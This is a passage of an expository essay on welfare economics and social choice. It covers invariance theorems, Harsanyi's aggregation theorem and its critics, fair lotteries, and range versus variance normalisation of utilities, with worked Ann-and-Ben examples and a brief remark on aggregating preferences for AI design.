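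This is surprisingly extreme, and it follows from how little information a comparison of levels contains. Suppose Ben is worse off than Ann, and a policy would raise him from 1 to 2 while lowering her from 10 to 9. A second policy would also raise him from 1 to 2 but lower her from 1,000 to 3. The four numbers come in the same order in both cases, so a common relabelling turns one case into the other. A rule that uses only comparisons of levels must therefore side with Ben in both cases or with Ann in both.

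Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, showed that a rule of this kind must follow the same sense of equity in all its choices as it does in conflicts between two people. To see this for leximin, suppose a rule sides with the worse-off person whenever only two people are affected and she stays the worse off. Start with three people at (1, 100, 100). Moving to (1.5, 50, 100) affects only the first two, and the first stays worse off, so the rule counts this as an improvement. Moving from there to (2, 50, 50) affects only the first and third, and is an improvement for the same reason. The rule must therefore prefer (2, 50, 50) to (1, 100, 100). With more steps, the same reasoning would justify large losses for a million people in return for a tiny gain to one, as long as they all remain better off than she is.

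### Comparing gains

Officials might instead be able to compare gains but not levels. They know that a point on Ann's scale is worth as much as a point on Ben's, but not where either scale starts. They may then add a different constant to each person's numbers and multiply all the numbers by the same positive factor.

Maximin is unreliable here, but the plain sum still works, as the middle row below shows. The last row applies the same square-root transformation to everyone's numbers. This preserves the order of their levels but distorts the sizes of their gains, so the sum becomes unreliable while maximin is unaffected.

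| Numbers used (Ann, Ben) | P | Q | R | Highest sum | Highest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 0 | 6, 3 | 0, 4 | P (10) | Q (3) |
| Ben's raised by 10 | 10, 10 | 6, 13 | 0, 14 | P (20) | P (10) |
| Square root of all | 3.16, 0 | 2.45, 1.73 | 0, 2 | Q (4.18) | Q (1.73) |

Raising Ben's numbers leaves the order of the totals unchanged, but it turns Ben from the worse-off person into the better-off one under Q. An official who can't compare levels can't tell which of the two he really is.

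d'Aspremont and Gevers adapted an argument by the mathematician John Milnor to show that, given independence, the stronger Pareto condition and anonymity, the sum is the only rule that survives. To see why, compare (1, 9) with (6, 4), which have the same total.

1. By anonymity we may put each list in ascending order, which gives (1, 9) and (4, 6).
2. Subtract 1 from the first person's numbers and 6 from the second's. This is a permitted shift, and it leaves (0, 3) and (3, 0).
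3. Put these in ascending order. Both lists are now (0, 3), so the original lists are equally good.

The same steps show that any two lists with equal totals tie. When the totals differ, we can rank the lists using the Pareto condition. For example, (6, 5) beats (6, 4) because one person does better and the other does equally well. Since (6, 4) ties with (1, 9), (6, 5) also beats (1, 9).

The theorem doesn't prove that a group should add up utilities with equal weights. It assumes that officials already have a common unit, so for Ann and Ben it takes as given k, the factor by which we stretch Ben's scale. It also assumes that officials can't compare utility levels, so they can't identify who is badly off and the rule can't take this into account. If we drop anonymity, a sum with a different fixed weight for each person also passes the invariance test.

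### Comparing both

With full comparability, officials can compare both levels and gains in utility between people. The only changes that preserve this information are adding the same constant to everyone's numbers and multiplying them all by the same positive factor. The sum and leximin both give the same ranking after these changes, and so do rules that lie between them. For example, a rule that counts the worse-off person's utility twice and the better-off person's once gives P 10, Q 12 and R 4, so Q ranks first.

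| What officials can compare | Changes that carry no information | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A separate increasing function for each person | Dictatorship |
| Levels only | The same increasing function for everyone | Leximin and leximax; maximin under a weaker Pareto condition |
| Gains only | A common stretch, with a separate shift for each person | The sum |
| Levels and gains | A common stretch and a common shift | All of these except dictatorship, and many compromises between them |

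Dictatorship also passes all four invariance tests, but anonymity excludes it from the lower three rows.

d'Aspremont and Gevers point out that their conditions for the sum and for leximin conflict only over which comparisons to allow. Someone might therefore choose leximin because ranking levels takes less information than measuring gains. They reject this reasoning, because once we allow comparisons at all, they think the savings are illusory and full comparability is the natural assumption. They left open which other rules it permits. Kevin Roberts answered this in 1980 for continuous rules, under which tiny changes in utility never cause a jump in the evaluation. Such a rule scores an option by its average utility plus a correction for how far people are from the average, and doubling all those distances doubles the correction. The rule that counts the worse-off person twice is of this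 type: it ranks options by the average minus one sixth of the gap between the two people.

The prioritarian rule that adds up square roots of welfare fails even here, because its choices depend on where zero lies.

### When the weights are known only roughly

These theorems treat each kind of comparison as either exact or impossible, yet most real comparisons are rough. As Pivato recounts, Sen modelled rough comparisons with a weighted sum of people's utilities, where we know only that the weights lie within some range. One option ranks above another if it has the higher total for every set of weights in the range. If the order depends on the weights, the options stay unranked.

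Suppose the official choosing for Ann and Ben is sure only that k lies between 1 and 3.

| Plan | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Q | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| R | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Q beats R at both ends of the range. The gap between their totals changes linearly with k, so Q also beats R everywhere in between, and the official can reject R. She can't yet choose between P and Q, because the range includes 4/3, the value at which Q overtakes P. To choose, she needs to know only whether k is above or below 4/3, so she doesn't have to decide between 2 and 3.

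A wide range of possible weights is enough to reach a decision when one side has far more at stake. In Sen's question about Nero, suppose that burning Rome raised Nero's welfare by 10 points on his own scale and lowered that of each of a million Romans by one point on theirs. If the Romans all have the same weight, the fire raises the total only if Nero's weight is more than 100,000 times as large as a Roman's. An official could believe that Nero's weight was anywhere from a thousandth of a Roman's to a thousand times as large, and still condemn the fire.

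If k could be any positive number, the official could rank one plan above another only when neither person preferred the second, which is the unanimity rule again. With an exact k, she could rank every pair of plans. Partial comparability covers the cases in between, but someone still has to choose the ends of the range. For example, an official who set the lower end at 1.5 instead of 1 would pick Q outright.

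An official can compare levels roughly too. To reject a plan under maximin, she only needs to know that someone under it is worse off than everyone under another plan. Ben prefers Q to P, so if she is also sure that Ben under P is worse off than Ann under Q, she can reject P. If she is sure that Ann under R is worse off than Ben under Q, she can reject R as well. These two rough comparisons are enough to choose Q, and she doesn't have to decide whether Ann or Ben is better off under it.

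Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, builds a general theory from comparisons like these. He starts from a partial ranking of personal situations, each consisting of a state of mind and a set of physical circumstances. The ranking follows each person's preferences about her own circumstances. Between people, he assumes only that whatever condition one person is in, another person would be at least as well off in some condition and no better off in some condition, though these conditions may be extreme.

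He compares whole societies in a utilitarian way by replacing each one with a lottery that gives an equal chance of being in any member's situation. One society is better than another if the partial ranking favours its lottery. He proves that whenever this method ranks two societies, every social ranking that meets his conditions must rank them the same way. He also concludes that very weak assumptions about interpersonal comparisons can narrow the options to a small part of those that survive the Pareto condition. How small a part depends on the case, and more than one option may remain.

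The gaps in such a ranking may reflect ignorance of a true and complete ranking, or there may be no fact to know. Pivato allows both interpretations. If the official stuck between P and Q is merely ignorant, more evidence about Ben might settle her choice, but if there is no fact about whether k is above or below 4/3, she could reasonably toss a coin.

### Does a limit on measurement limit ethics?

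All the theorems depend on invariance, and Sen noticed a problem with it in 1977. If everyone's utility numbers double, either everyone's welfare has doubled or someone has halved the unit of measurement. The ranking should clearly stay the same after a change of unit. But Sen's rules take only the numbers as input, so invariance also requires them to give the same ranking when welfare itself has doubled, which is an ethical claim we might want to deny.

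Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, give an example that is easiest to follow if welfare is years of life. Option x gives two people 40 and 70 years, and option y gives them 50 each. The society maximises the total as long as everyone reaches a minimum of 25 years, and otherwise applies maximin. It picks x, which gives 110 years in total against 100 for y. Now suppose all these lifespans are halved, so that x gives 20 and 35 years and y gives 25 each. Because 20 is below the minimum, maximin applies and the society picks y. Recording these shorter lives in half-years returns the numbers to (40, 70) and (50, 50). A rule that uses only these numbers has to pick x again, although only the unit has changed since the society picked y.

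Morreau and Weymark solve this by giving the rule the scale along with the numbers. The minimum becomes 50 when the unit is half a year, and the society picks y as it should. With this small change, most of the theorems no longer apply, because invariance only requires us to translate the rule correctly from one unit to another. It no longer favours the sum, leximin or dictatorship.

Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, replaces utility numbers with the levels of welfare they stand for. He then constructs rules that compare only levels but are neither leximin nor leximax. One rule picks the option that puts the most people above a particular level of welfare and breaks ties with leximin. This does not require measuring gains, just as a collector who accepts only rocks above a certain hardness doesn't need to know how much harder one rock is than another. A similar rule avoids Arrow's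 dictator without comparing people at all. It sets a separate threshold for each person, counts how many people are above their own, and uses a fixed order of priority among people only to break ties.

He applies the same idea to priority for the worse off when welfare has a common unit and a zero. One prioritarian rule gives a person with welfare v a score of −e^(−v/λ), where e is about 2.718 and λ is a fixed amount of welfare, and ranks options by the total score. If everyone is at λ, the average score is −0.368. If half the people are at λ/2 and half at 2λ, it is −0.371, so the equal society is better. If everyone's welfare then falls by half, the averages become −0.607 and −0.573, and the unequal society is better. The rule therefore violates the usual invariance condition. But it still gives the same ranking in any unit, because λ is an amount of welfare and is converted along with v.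 Similarly, physicists can describe radioactive decay with a half-life without supposing that time has a natural unit.

A defender of invariance can reply that nothing in the structure of welfare marks out one level as special, so a rule that relies on one, such as λ or the minimum of 25 years, needs an ethical reason for putting it there and not slightly higher. Nebel partly agrees. He thinks that a single general principle lies behind all the invariance conditions, and that it gets some support from the nature of value and how we could come to know about it. Other things being equal, he prefers theories that satisfy this principle, but he thinks we can reasonably reject it.

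The reply is fair, but it defends invariance as an ethical principle, whereas in Sen's framework invariance was supposed to follow from what we can measure. The reply is also stronger against some thresholds than others. A poverty line for lifespan or nutrition rests on reasons people can debate, even if its exact position is somewhat arbitrary. The separate thresholds for Ann and Ben are harder to defend. Counting heads gives Ann's crossing of her threshold the same importance as Ben's crossing of his, and an official who knows nothing about how their lives compare would struggle to justify that.

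## What does Harsanyi's theorem settle about the weights?

Each rule in the previous section starts from utility numbers, and someone must first decide which comparisons between people those numbers support. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a theorem that starts only from preferences over gambles. It assumes no comparisons between people, yet it leads to a weighted sum. This aggregation theorem has three assumptions:

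1. Each person's preferences over lotteries meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so each person has a utility function.
2. The group's ranking of lotteries meets the same conditions, so the group has a utility function W.
3. The group respects unanimous preferences. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. If someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the group prefers the first.

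Then, whichever utility functions we choose to represent the n people and the group, there are positive weights w and a constant b such that

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + b.

Harsanyi originally used only the part of assumption 3 about indifference, which still gives a weighted sum but allows zero or negative weights. For example, a group that ranks plans by Ann's utility minus Ben's is indifferent whenever both of them are. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and it can fail when they don't.

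### A proof for two people

Plans P, Q and R give Ann and Ben utilities of (10, 0), (6, 3) and (0, 4). We can plot these as points, with Ann's utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis. A coin toss between two plans lies halfway along the line between them, and the lotteries over all three plans fill a triangle. The triangle is convex, meaning that the line between any two of its points stays inside it.

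1. Two lotteries at the same point give Ann the same expected utility, and likewise Ben. Both are indifferent, so the group is too. Its ranking therefore depends only on where a lottery lies in the triangle.
2. If the group is indifferent between points X and Y, it is also indifferent between X and any mixture of X and Y, because it ranks lotteries by expected utility. So every point on the line from X to Y ties.
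3. Now mix X and Y with the same third point Z, in the same proportion. By independence, the two mixtures also tie, and the line between them is parallel to the line from X to Y. By varying Z and the proportion, we can draw such a line through any point inside the triangle. The group's ties therefore form a set of parallel lines.
4. These lines must slope downwards. On a line that sloped upwards, one point would be better for both people than another, and assumption 3 forbids a tie between them. It forbids ties along horizontal and vertical lines for the same reason.

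Suppose Ben gains s points on his scale for each point Ann loses on hers as we move along one of these lines. Then s·u(Ann) + u(Ben) stays the same along the line, and it is larger on lines further up and to the right. The group therefore ranks lotteries by this weighted sum. Dividing the sum by s gives Ann a weight of 1, as in the earlier sections, and Ben a weight of k = 1/s.

We can find the slope from a single tie, such as the earlier one between P and an even chance of Q or R. That lottery lies at (3, 3.5), so in moving to it from P, Ann loses 7 points and Ben gains 3.5. This means s is 1/2 and k is 2.

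The group's favourite plan is where a line with this slope last touches the triangle as it slides up and to the right. In that position it is a supporting line, which means that it touches the triangle and the whole triangle lies on one side of it. With k = 2 it touches only at Q. The edge from P to Q falls by 3/4 of a point for each point across, and the edge from R to Q falls by 1/6. A line with a slope between these two touches at Q, so the group picks Q for every k between 4/3 and 6, as we found earlier by adding up the numbers.

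### The weights can still be almost anything

The proof shows that such a group acts on some k, but any positive k satisfies the assumptions. An official can use k = 0.001 or k = 1,000 without ever going against a unanimous preference. Assumption 3 rules out a dictator, but it allows one person's utility to count a million times as much as another's.

A person's weight also changes whenever we rescale that person's utilities. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that we can always choose scales that turn the weighted sum into an unweighted one. So an unweighted sum is no evidence that the group treats people equally.

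Even when the scales are fixed, the weights are not unique if one person's utility is a combination of other people's, as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) show in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. Suppose Carl's utility always equals Ann's plus Ben's. A group that gives each of the three a weight of 1 gets the total 2u(Ann) + 2u(Ben). It gets the same total if it gives Ann and Ben a weight of 3 each and Carl a weight of −1. So nobody could tell from the group's choices whether Carl's weight is positive or negative.

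This limits the theorem's use in designing AI systems. The online post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies it to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The post recommends normalising everyone's utility function and adding the results, and warns that any alternative can lead the AI to choose something worse for everyone. The theorem supports adding utilities but not any particular normalisation, because an AI that maximises the weighted sum avoids such choices with any positive weights.

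Philosophers disagree about how the theorem relates to interpersonal comparisons. Harsanyi compared the weights to subjective probabilities. A rational person acts as if she assigned probabilities to hypotheses, even when she has little evidence, and he thought a rational and impartial person likewise acts as if she compared people's gains. Broome thinks that the theorem presupposes such comparisons. On Nebel's reading, Broome also thinks the theorem gives us a way to make them, because we decide whether Ann's or Ben's benefit is larger by weighing one against the other. Richard Jeffrey claimed that comparisons follow from a social ranking that we judge to be fair. Nebel himself thinks the theorem neither presupposes nor implies comparisons, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) agree in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. This fits the proof above, which used only the group's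 ties. If an official favours Ben because he is her nephew, her k rises without any change in how much she thinks he gains.

### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi also gave an argument in which equality has a clear role. He took a person's moral preferences to be those she would have if she had an equal chance of being each member of society, with that member's tastes and circumstances. This imaginary chooser is the impartial observer. She must rank lotteries by expected utility, and when she imagines being Ben for certain, she must rank them as Ben does. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call the second requirement the principle of acceptance.

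The observer's utility for being Ben must therefore be a stretch and a shift of Ben's own utility, c·u(Ben) + d. If she uses Ann's scale for being Ann, each plan has the value

½ × u(Ann) + ½ × (c·u(Ben) + d).

The two halves come from the equal chance of being either person, but c comes from the observer's judgement of how much better Ben's best outcome is than his worst, measured in Ann's units. Suppose d = 0. One observer may think Ben's range is worth 8 of Ann's points, so c is 2. She values P at 5, Q at 6 and R at 4, and picks Q. Another may think it is worth only 4 points, so c is 1. She values P at 5, Q at 4.5 and R at 2, and picks P. Both observers are impartial in Harsanyi's sense.

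In the first section, we split k into a conversion rate c and an ethical priority e. The equal chance sets e to 1. If the observer instead had a two-thirds chance of being Ben, e would be 2. The equal chance is therefore itself an ethical postulate, even if an attractive one, contrary to a claim of Harsanyi's that *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, an online explanation, quotes. He claimed that rational impersonal preferences lead to the average of everyone's utilities without any additional ethical postulates. The observer also still has to get c from her extended preferences, which face the objections we saw earlier.

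Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also derive equal weights from the aggregation theorem by adding a principle of impartiality: two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. If Ann at level 1 and Ben at level 5 is as good as Ann at level 5 and Ben at level 1, then rising from level 1 to level 5 must add as much to W for Ann as for Ben. The same holds for every pair of levels, so both people's welfare must enter the total in the same way. But to apply the principle, we must already know when Ann and Ben are equally well off. *Measure of Morality* (2025) also includes impartiality as a separate premise, and McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas build comparisons between people into the ranking they start from. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives equal weights from other conditions, once everyone's utilities are on a standard scale.

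Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing their place in society, but he didn't let them use probabilities. He argued that they would choose by maximin, which picks the society whose worst-off person has the highest welfare. Suppose one society gives a single person welfare of 1 and a million others 100, while another gives everyone 2. Harsanyi's observer would choose the first society, while Rawls's chooser would choose the second. Since maximin doesn't compare gains, Rawls doesn't need welfare weights.

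### Does the theorem support adding up welfare?

Sen accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it justified utilitarianism. He argued that utilities built from choices between gambles need not measure welfare. In a passage that Fleurbaey and Mongin quote, Sen complained that Harsanyi had established "only linearity".

For example, let k = 2 and put Ann's and Ben's utilities on a common scale, as (10, 0) for P, (6, 6) for Q and (0, 8) for R. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their welfare.

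| Plan | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 0 | **100** | 10 |
| Q | 36 | 36 | 72 | **12** |
| R | 0 | 64 | 64 | 8 |

A group that meets all three of Harsanyi's assumptions can pick Q here, although P gives the most welfare, by following the earlier prioritarian rule of adding up square roots of welfare. Ann is indifferent between a certain welfare of 36 from Q and a 60% chance of P, which gives her 60 on average. She is therefore averse to risks to her welfare, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the group must be averse to inequality in the same way. If people were neutral about such risks, the theorem would lead to utilitarianism.

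The economist John Weymark added that the choice of numbers is arbitrary. We could just as well represent Ann's preferences over outcomes that involve no risk by the square of her utility. The group's formula would then contain a square root and no longer be a plain sum, but it would rank outcomes the same way.

Harsanyi never answered Sen directly, but replied that if we rank policies by a weighted sum of these utilities, it is pointless to disguise them by refusing to call them welfare. Greaves gives him a better defence. She argues that "welfare" was indefinite when the early utilitarians used it. They could say which of two lives was better, but not exactly how much better. Similarly, whether one cubic box is twice as big as another has no definite answer until we decide whether "big" refers to side length, face area or volume. If she is right, Harsanyi was entitled to make "welfare"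 precise by measuring it with gambles.

There are other ways to make it precise, though. Health economists, for example, ask how many years in good health are as good as ten years in some worse state. An answer of four years gives that state a value of 0.4, which may differ from the value that gambles give it. Greaves's defence clears Harsanyi of confusing two quantities, but it also weakens his conclusion. A prioritarian can accept his definition of welfare and still rank the three plans as before, because she only has to change how she describes the ranking.

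Fleurbaey and Mongin try to meet Sen's objection without defining welfare in terms of gambles. They begin with a utilitarian who ranks risk-free outcomes by total welfare, and assume that she can extend her ranking to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's assumptions. By the theorem, she must then also rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities. If the possible outcomes are varied enough, the two sums can give the same ranking only if each person's utility equals their welfare multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. So anyone else who meets Harsanyi's assumptions must also rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin admit that these weights may still be unequal.

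This argument depends mostly on the assumption about the utilitarian. In the square-root example, Ann prefers Q for certain to a coin toss between P and R, because Q gives her a utility of 6 and the toss gives her an expected utility of 5. Suppose the choice didn't affect Ben. A utilitarian who maximises expected total welfare would choose the toss, since it gives Ann 50 units of welfare on average and Q gives her only 36. The utilitarian would then be overriding Ann's preference even though nobody else objected to it. Fleurbaey and Mongin say they know of no utilitarian theorist who would give up Harsanyi's assumptions, but Sen could reply that utilitarians have to choose between those assumptions and maximising expected total welfare.

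A more direct way to complete Harsanyi's argument is to claim that what is best for a person is whatever gives her the most expected welfare. Broome thinks this is implausible at first sight, because it implies that it would be better for someone to stake a good life on a slightly favourable double-or-nothing bet than to keep it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give the claim some indirect support by arguing that, if the principle of impartiality holds, the same attitude to risk must be right for everyone, and risk neutrality is the least arbitrary candidate. Their argument concerns what is good for people rather than what they prefer. People differ in how cautious they are, so a group that respected their actual preferences could not use one attitude to risk for all of them.

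### Fair lotteries

The economist Peter Diamond objected to assumption 2 in 1967. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug, and Ann and Ben would each gain one unit of utility from it on a common scale. The hospital is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Ben. If its ranking satisfies independence, tossing a coin is no better than handing the dose to Ann. Yet the toss gives Ben a chance, and many people think that makes it fairer.

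Public bodies sometimes act on this idea. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, lists the American lotteries for Green Cards and the Vietnam draft, and random calls for jury service. These treat people equally before the draw but not after it. He notes that democracies more often insist on equal results, such as requiring people with the same income and deductions to pay the same tax.

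A defender of Harsanyi can say that the hospital has described its outcomes too crudely. "Ben loses a fair draw" may be better for him than "Ben is passed over". If so, the coin toss leads to different outcomes, and independence no longer rules out preferring the toss. This reply works if people care how they lost. But if we may redescribe outcomes whenever independence has an implication we dislike, it no longer constrains anything.

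Diamond's view also has a problem. If the coin has landed in Ann's favour, the hospital again has a choice between giving her the dose and tossing a coin, and the reason for tossing the first time seems to apply again. The hospital can reply that Ben has already had his chance, but then its ranking depends on the past as well as on the current options.

Egalitarians also have a reason to reject assumption 3, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's own derivation of the theorem makes easy to see. Suppose one coin toss leaves both Ann and Ben well off on heads and neither on tails. Another leaves only Ann well off on heads and only Ben on tails. Each person has a 50% chance of doing well in both cases, so each is indifferent, and the group must be indifferent too. If we set W to 0 when neither is well off, then

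½ × W(both) = ½ × W(only Ann) + ½ × W(only Ben).

Doubling each side shows that the value of both doing well is the sum of the values of each doing well alone. This additivity therefore depends on the group being indifferent between the two coin tosses. Someone who dislikes unequal results prefers the first toss because it always leaves Ann and Ben equally well off.

### Finding the weights from a group's choices

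If a society doesn't maximise expected utility, its choices can contain more information about the weights. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a preprint from Bielefeld University, assumes, like Harsanyi, that each person maximises expected utility, but doesn't require society to. Mononen considers a society that has a set of possible weights and values each option by the lowest weighted average of people's utilities that any weights in the set give. He proves that we can identify both the set of weights and the common scale of utility if every transfer of utility from one person to another would change social welfare in some situation. A society that maximises expected utility is the special case in which we cannot separate the weights from the scale.

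Suppose Ann and Ben's society scores each option by giving the worse-off person a weight of 3/4 and the better-off person 1/4, using the common scale with k = 2. An outsider doesn't know this k. The society scores P at 2.5, R at 2 and Q at 6. A coin toss between P and R gives Ann an expected utility of 5 and Ben 4, so the society scores the toss at 4.25. It therefore prefers the toss to either P or R for certain, as Diamond thought a society might.

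The outsider should look for neutral lotteries. A lottery is neutral if mixing any two options with it, in the same proportion, never changes how the society ranks them. P is not neutral, because the society prefers P to R but prefers an even mixture of R and P to P. Q is neutral, and so is a lottery with a 4/9 chance of P and a 5/9 chance of R. Mononen shows that, under his conditions, neutral lotteries give everyone the same utility. Moving from this lottery to Q raises Ann's expected utility by 14/9 on her scale and Ben's by 7/9 on his original scale. Since Ann and Ben have equal utility in both lotteries, these gains must be equal, so each of Ben's points is worth two of Ann's, and k is 2. If the society maximised expected utility, every lottery would be neutral, and the outsider could not use this method to find k.

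This method separates the conversion rate from the ethical priority, which an expected-utility group's choices cannot do. However, it reveals only the comparison a society acts on, and that comparison may be wrong. If a society followed Robbins's high-caste visitor, a high-caste person would appear to gain ten times as much. The method also assumes the society follows a rule of this kind, and Mononen leaves open whether it works for other rules.

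### When the group almost respects unanimity

Real groups may also break assumption 3 occasionally. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) shows that small violations have small effects if everyone, including the group, still maximises expected utility. Suppose a committee's utility runs from 0 to 100, and whenever every member likes one option at least as much as another, the committee scores the first no more than 4 points below the second. Then some weighted sum of the members' utilities, with no negative weights and possibly a constant added, is within 2 points of the committee's utility for every option. So if two options differ by more than 4 points in the weighted sum, the committee ranks them in the same order as the sum does. In general, the gap between the sum and the group's utility is at most half the largest violation.

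The result is uninformative if the violations are too large. In one of Nascimento's examples, two people have opposite preferences about whether the first of three outcomes happens, and neither cares which of the other two happens instead. The decision-maker cares only about whether the third happens. The two people are therefore indifferent between the second and third outcomes, while the decision-maker's utility differs between them by its whole range. With a violation this large, no weighted sum of the two people's utilities comes usefully close to the decision-maker's.

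Nascimento also notes that the bound stays the same if we rescale the members' utilities, because we can adjust their weights to match.

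## Can rescaling everyone's utilities make the weights fair?

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. One way to choose them is to normalise everyone's utilities before adding them. This uses only each person's own preferences, so no official has to judge whether Ann feels things more strongly than Ben.

Range normalisation, also called the zero-one rule, gives each person's worst option 0 and best option 1:

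r(x) = (u(x) − lowest u) / (highest u − lowest u).

Relative utilitarianism is the view that a group should add up these rescaled utilities and pick the option with the highest total. Variance normalisation instead divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation σ, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average:

v(x) = u(x) / σ, where σ² = Σ p(x) × (u(x) − m)².

Here m is the person's average utility and p(x) is option x's share in that average. Someone has to state these shares first. With ten options and equal shares, each p(x) is 1/10.

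Range and variance normalisation both remove the effect of a utility function's arbitrary scale, since doubling all of Ben's numbers doubles both his range and his standard deviation σ. For the plans P = (10, 0), Q = (6, 3) and R = (0, 4), range normalisation multiplies Ben's numbers by k = 10/4 = 2.5 relative to Ann's. Variance normalisation with equal shares gives k ≈ 2.42. Q has the highest total under both rules.

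### A case where the two rules disagree

Suppose there are ten options. Ann's utility is 1 for P, 0.1 for Q and 0 for the other eight. Ben's utility is 1 for Q and four others, and 0 for P and the remaining four. Both scales already run from 0 to 1, so range normalisation changes nothing.

Variance normalisation divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, σ. With equal shares, Ann's utilities average 0.11 and their squares average 0.101, so her variance is 0.101 − 0.11² = 0.0889 and her σ is about 0.298. Ben's σ is 0.5. Dividing by σ multiplies Ann's utilities by about 3.35 and Ben's by 2.

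| Option | Ann | Ben | Range sum | Variance sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | **3.35** |
| Q | 0.1 | 1 | **1.1** | 2.34 |
| Each of four others | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| Each of the last four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ten options form 45 pairs. Ben has his whole range at stake in 25 of them, while Ann has a large stake only in the nine that include P. Variance normalisation gives Ann more weight in the choices she cares about, to make up for there being fewer of them. Range normalisation does not adjust for how often each person has something at stake.

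### Axioms for the range rule

The economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave the best-known defence of relative utilitarianism in 1999. They weakened Arrow's conditions and proved that, for preferences over lotteries, relative utilitarianism is the only rule that meets the weaker conditions. The result excludes groups in which some people have identical or exactly opposite preferences. Their central condition is that adding or removing redundant options must not change how the group ranks the rest. An option is redundant if some lottery over the other options is exactly as good for everyone.

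*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, by Philipp Peitler and Karl Schlag, reaches the same rule by a simpler proof from stronger conditions. They require the group to maximise expected utility, respect the stronger Pareto condition and treat people anonymously. They then separate two restrictions that Arrow had combined:

- Independence: the ranking of the available options can't depend on preferences about unavailable ones.
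- Menu independence: removing an available option can't change the ranking of those that remain.

No rule can meet all of these conditions, so Peitler and Schlag relax one restriction at a time. The relaxed restriction still covers any option that nobody thinks is better than their best other option or worse than their worst. If they relax menu independence, the only rule left is to rescale each person's utilities from 0 to 1 over the available options and add them. If they relax independence, the only rule left does the same over all possible options. Both proofs need at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people. With fewer than 2n + 1, other rules also meet the conditions.

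Ann and Ben's three plans show where the weights come from. P is Ann's best plan and Ben's worst, and R is the reverse. Q lies within both people's ranges, so removing it can't change how P ranks against R. With only P and R left, swapping Ann's and Ben's preferences is equivalent to swapping the plans' names. Anonymity requires the ranking to stay the same when the preferences are swapped, and Peitler and Schlag prove that in this situation the ranking can't depend on the plans' names either. P and R must therefore tie, so 10 = 4k and k = 2.5.

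The argument depends on that tie. An official might believe that R would transform Ben's life while P would merely please Ann, but under these conditions she can't use that belief unless it shows up in someone's preferences over the options. The conditions also assume that only the ends of a person's scale matter. Variance normalisation violates them, because with equal shares, listing R twice raises k from 2.42 to 2.59.

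### Variance and an "equal say"

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue for variance normalisation in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They write mainly about moral uncertainty, where one person must act without knowing which moral theory is right. The theories' scores lack a common unit, just as people's utilities do, and the same mathematics applies. They think a good normalisation should give each theory or person an equal say.

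Sen doubted that the zero-one rule was especially fair, because other rules looked just as symmetrical, such as giving each person's worst option 0 and making their utilities add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer with an example of two people with mirror-image preferences. The first loves one option out of ten and is indifferent among the rest, while the second hates one option and is indifferent among the rest. Under Sen's alternative, the first person's favourite gets 1, while the second person's nine good options get 1/9 each. The first person then has nine times the weight of the second for no apparent reason. Range and variance normalisation both give them equal weight.

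They argue against the range rule with the example of Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at her door, and lying could save her family. The utilitarian scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, while the absolutist scale has only two levels, forbidden and permitted. After range normalisation, the lie is as bad for the absolutist as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is for the utilitarian, so the rule requires Sophie to tell the truth. The range rule gives a lot of influence to anyone who sorts options into two levels, as Ben does in the ten-option case.

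They then define "equal say" in two ways. The first treats a person's utilities for n options as a point in n-dimensional space. Someone who is indifferent between all the options has equal coordinates and no influence on the choice, so we can measure a person's say by the distance from their point to the nearest point with equal coordinates. This distance is about 7.12 for Ann's (10, 6, 0) and about 2.94 for Ben's (0, 3, 4). Multiplying Ben's utilities by 2.42 makes the distances equal. This is the variance weight, because the distance is proportional to the standard deviation.

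If distance instead means the largest gap in any one coordinate, the same argument leads to range normalisation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer straight-line distance because it treats every direction in the space alike, but concede it is not obviously correct.

The other way uses an idea from the theory of voting power. Suppose we give Ann a tiny amount of extra weight, knowing nothing about how everyone else's weight will be divided among the options.

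1. The chance that this changes the choice from option B to option A is proportional to u(A) − u(B), the gap between them on her scale.
2. If it does change the choice, she gains u(A) − u(B).
3. Her expected benefit from this pair is therefore proportional to the square of the gap.
4. Averaged over all pairs, the squared gap is twice the variance.

Giving everyone the same expected benefit from extra weight therefore means giving everyone the same variance. If we leave out step 2 and count only the chance of changing the outcome, the gap isn't squared, and the rule equalises the average gap instead. Including step 2 is more natural, since people want to win the choices that matter most to them. But step 1 depends on assuming that we know nothing that distinguishes one option from another, which is rarely true of a real decision.

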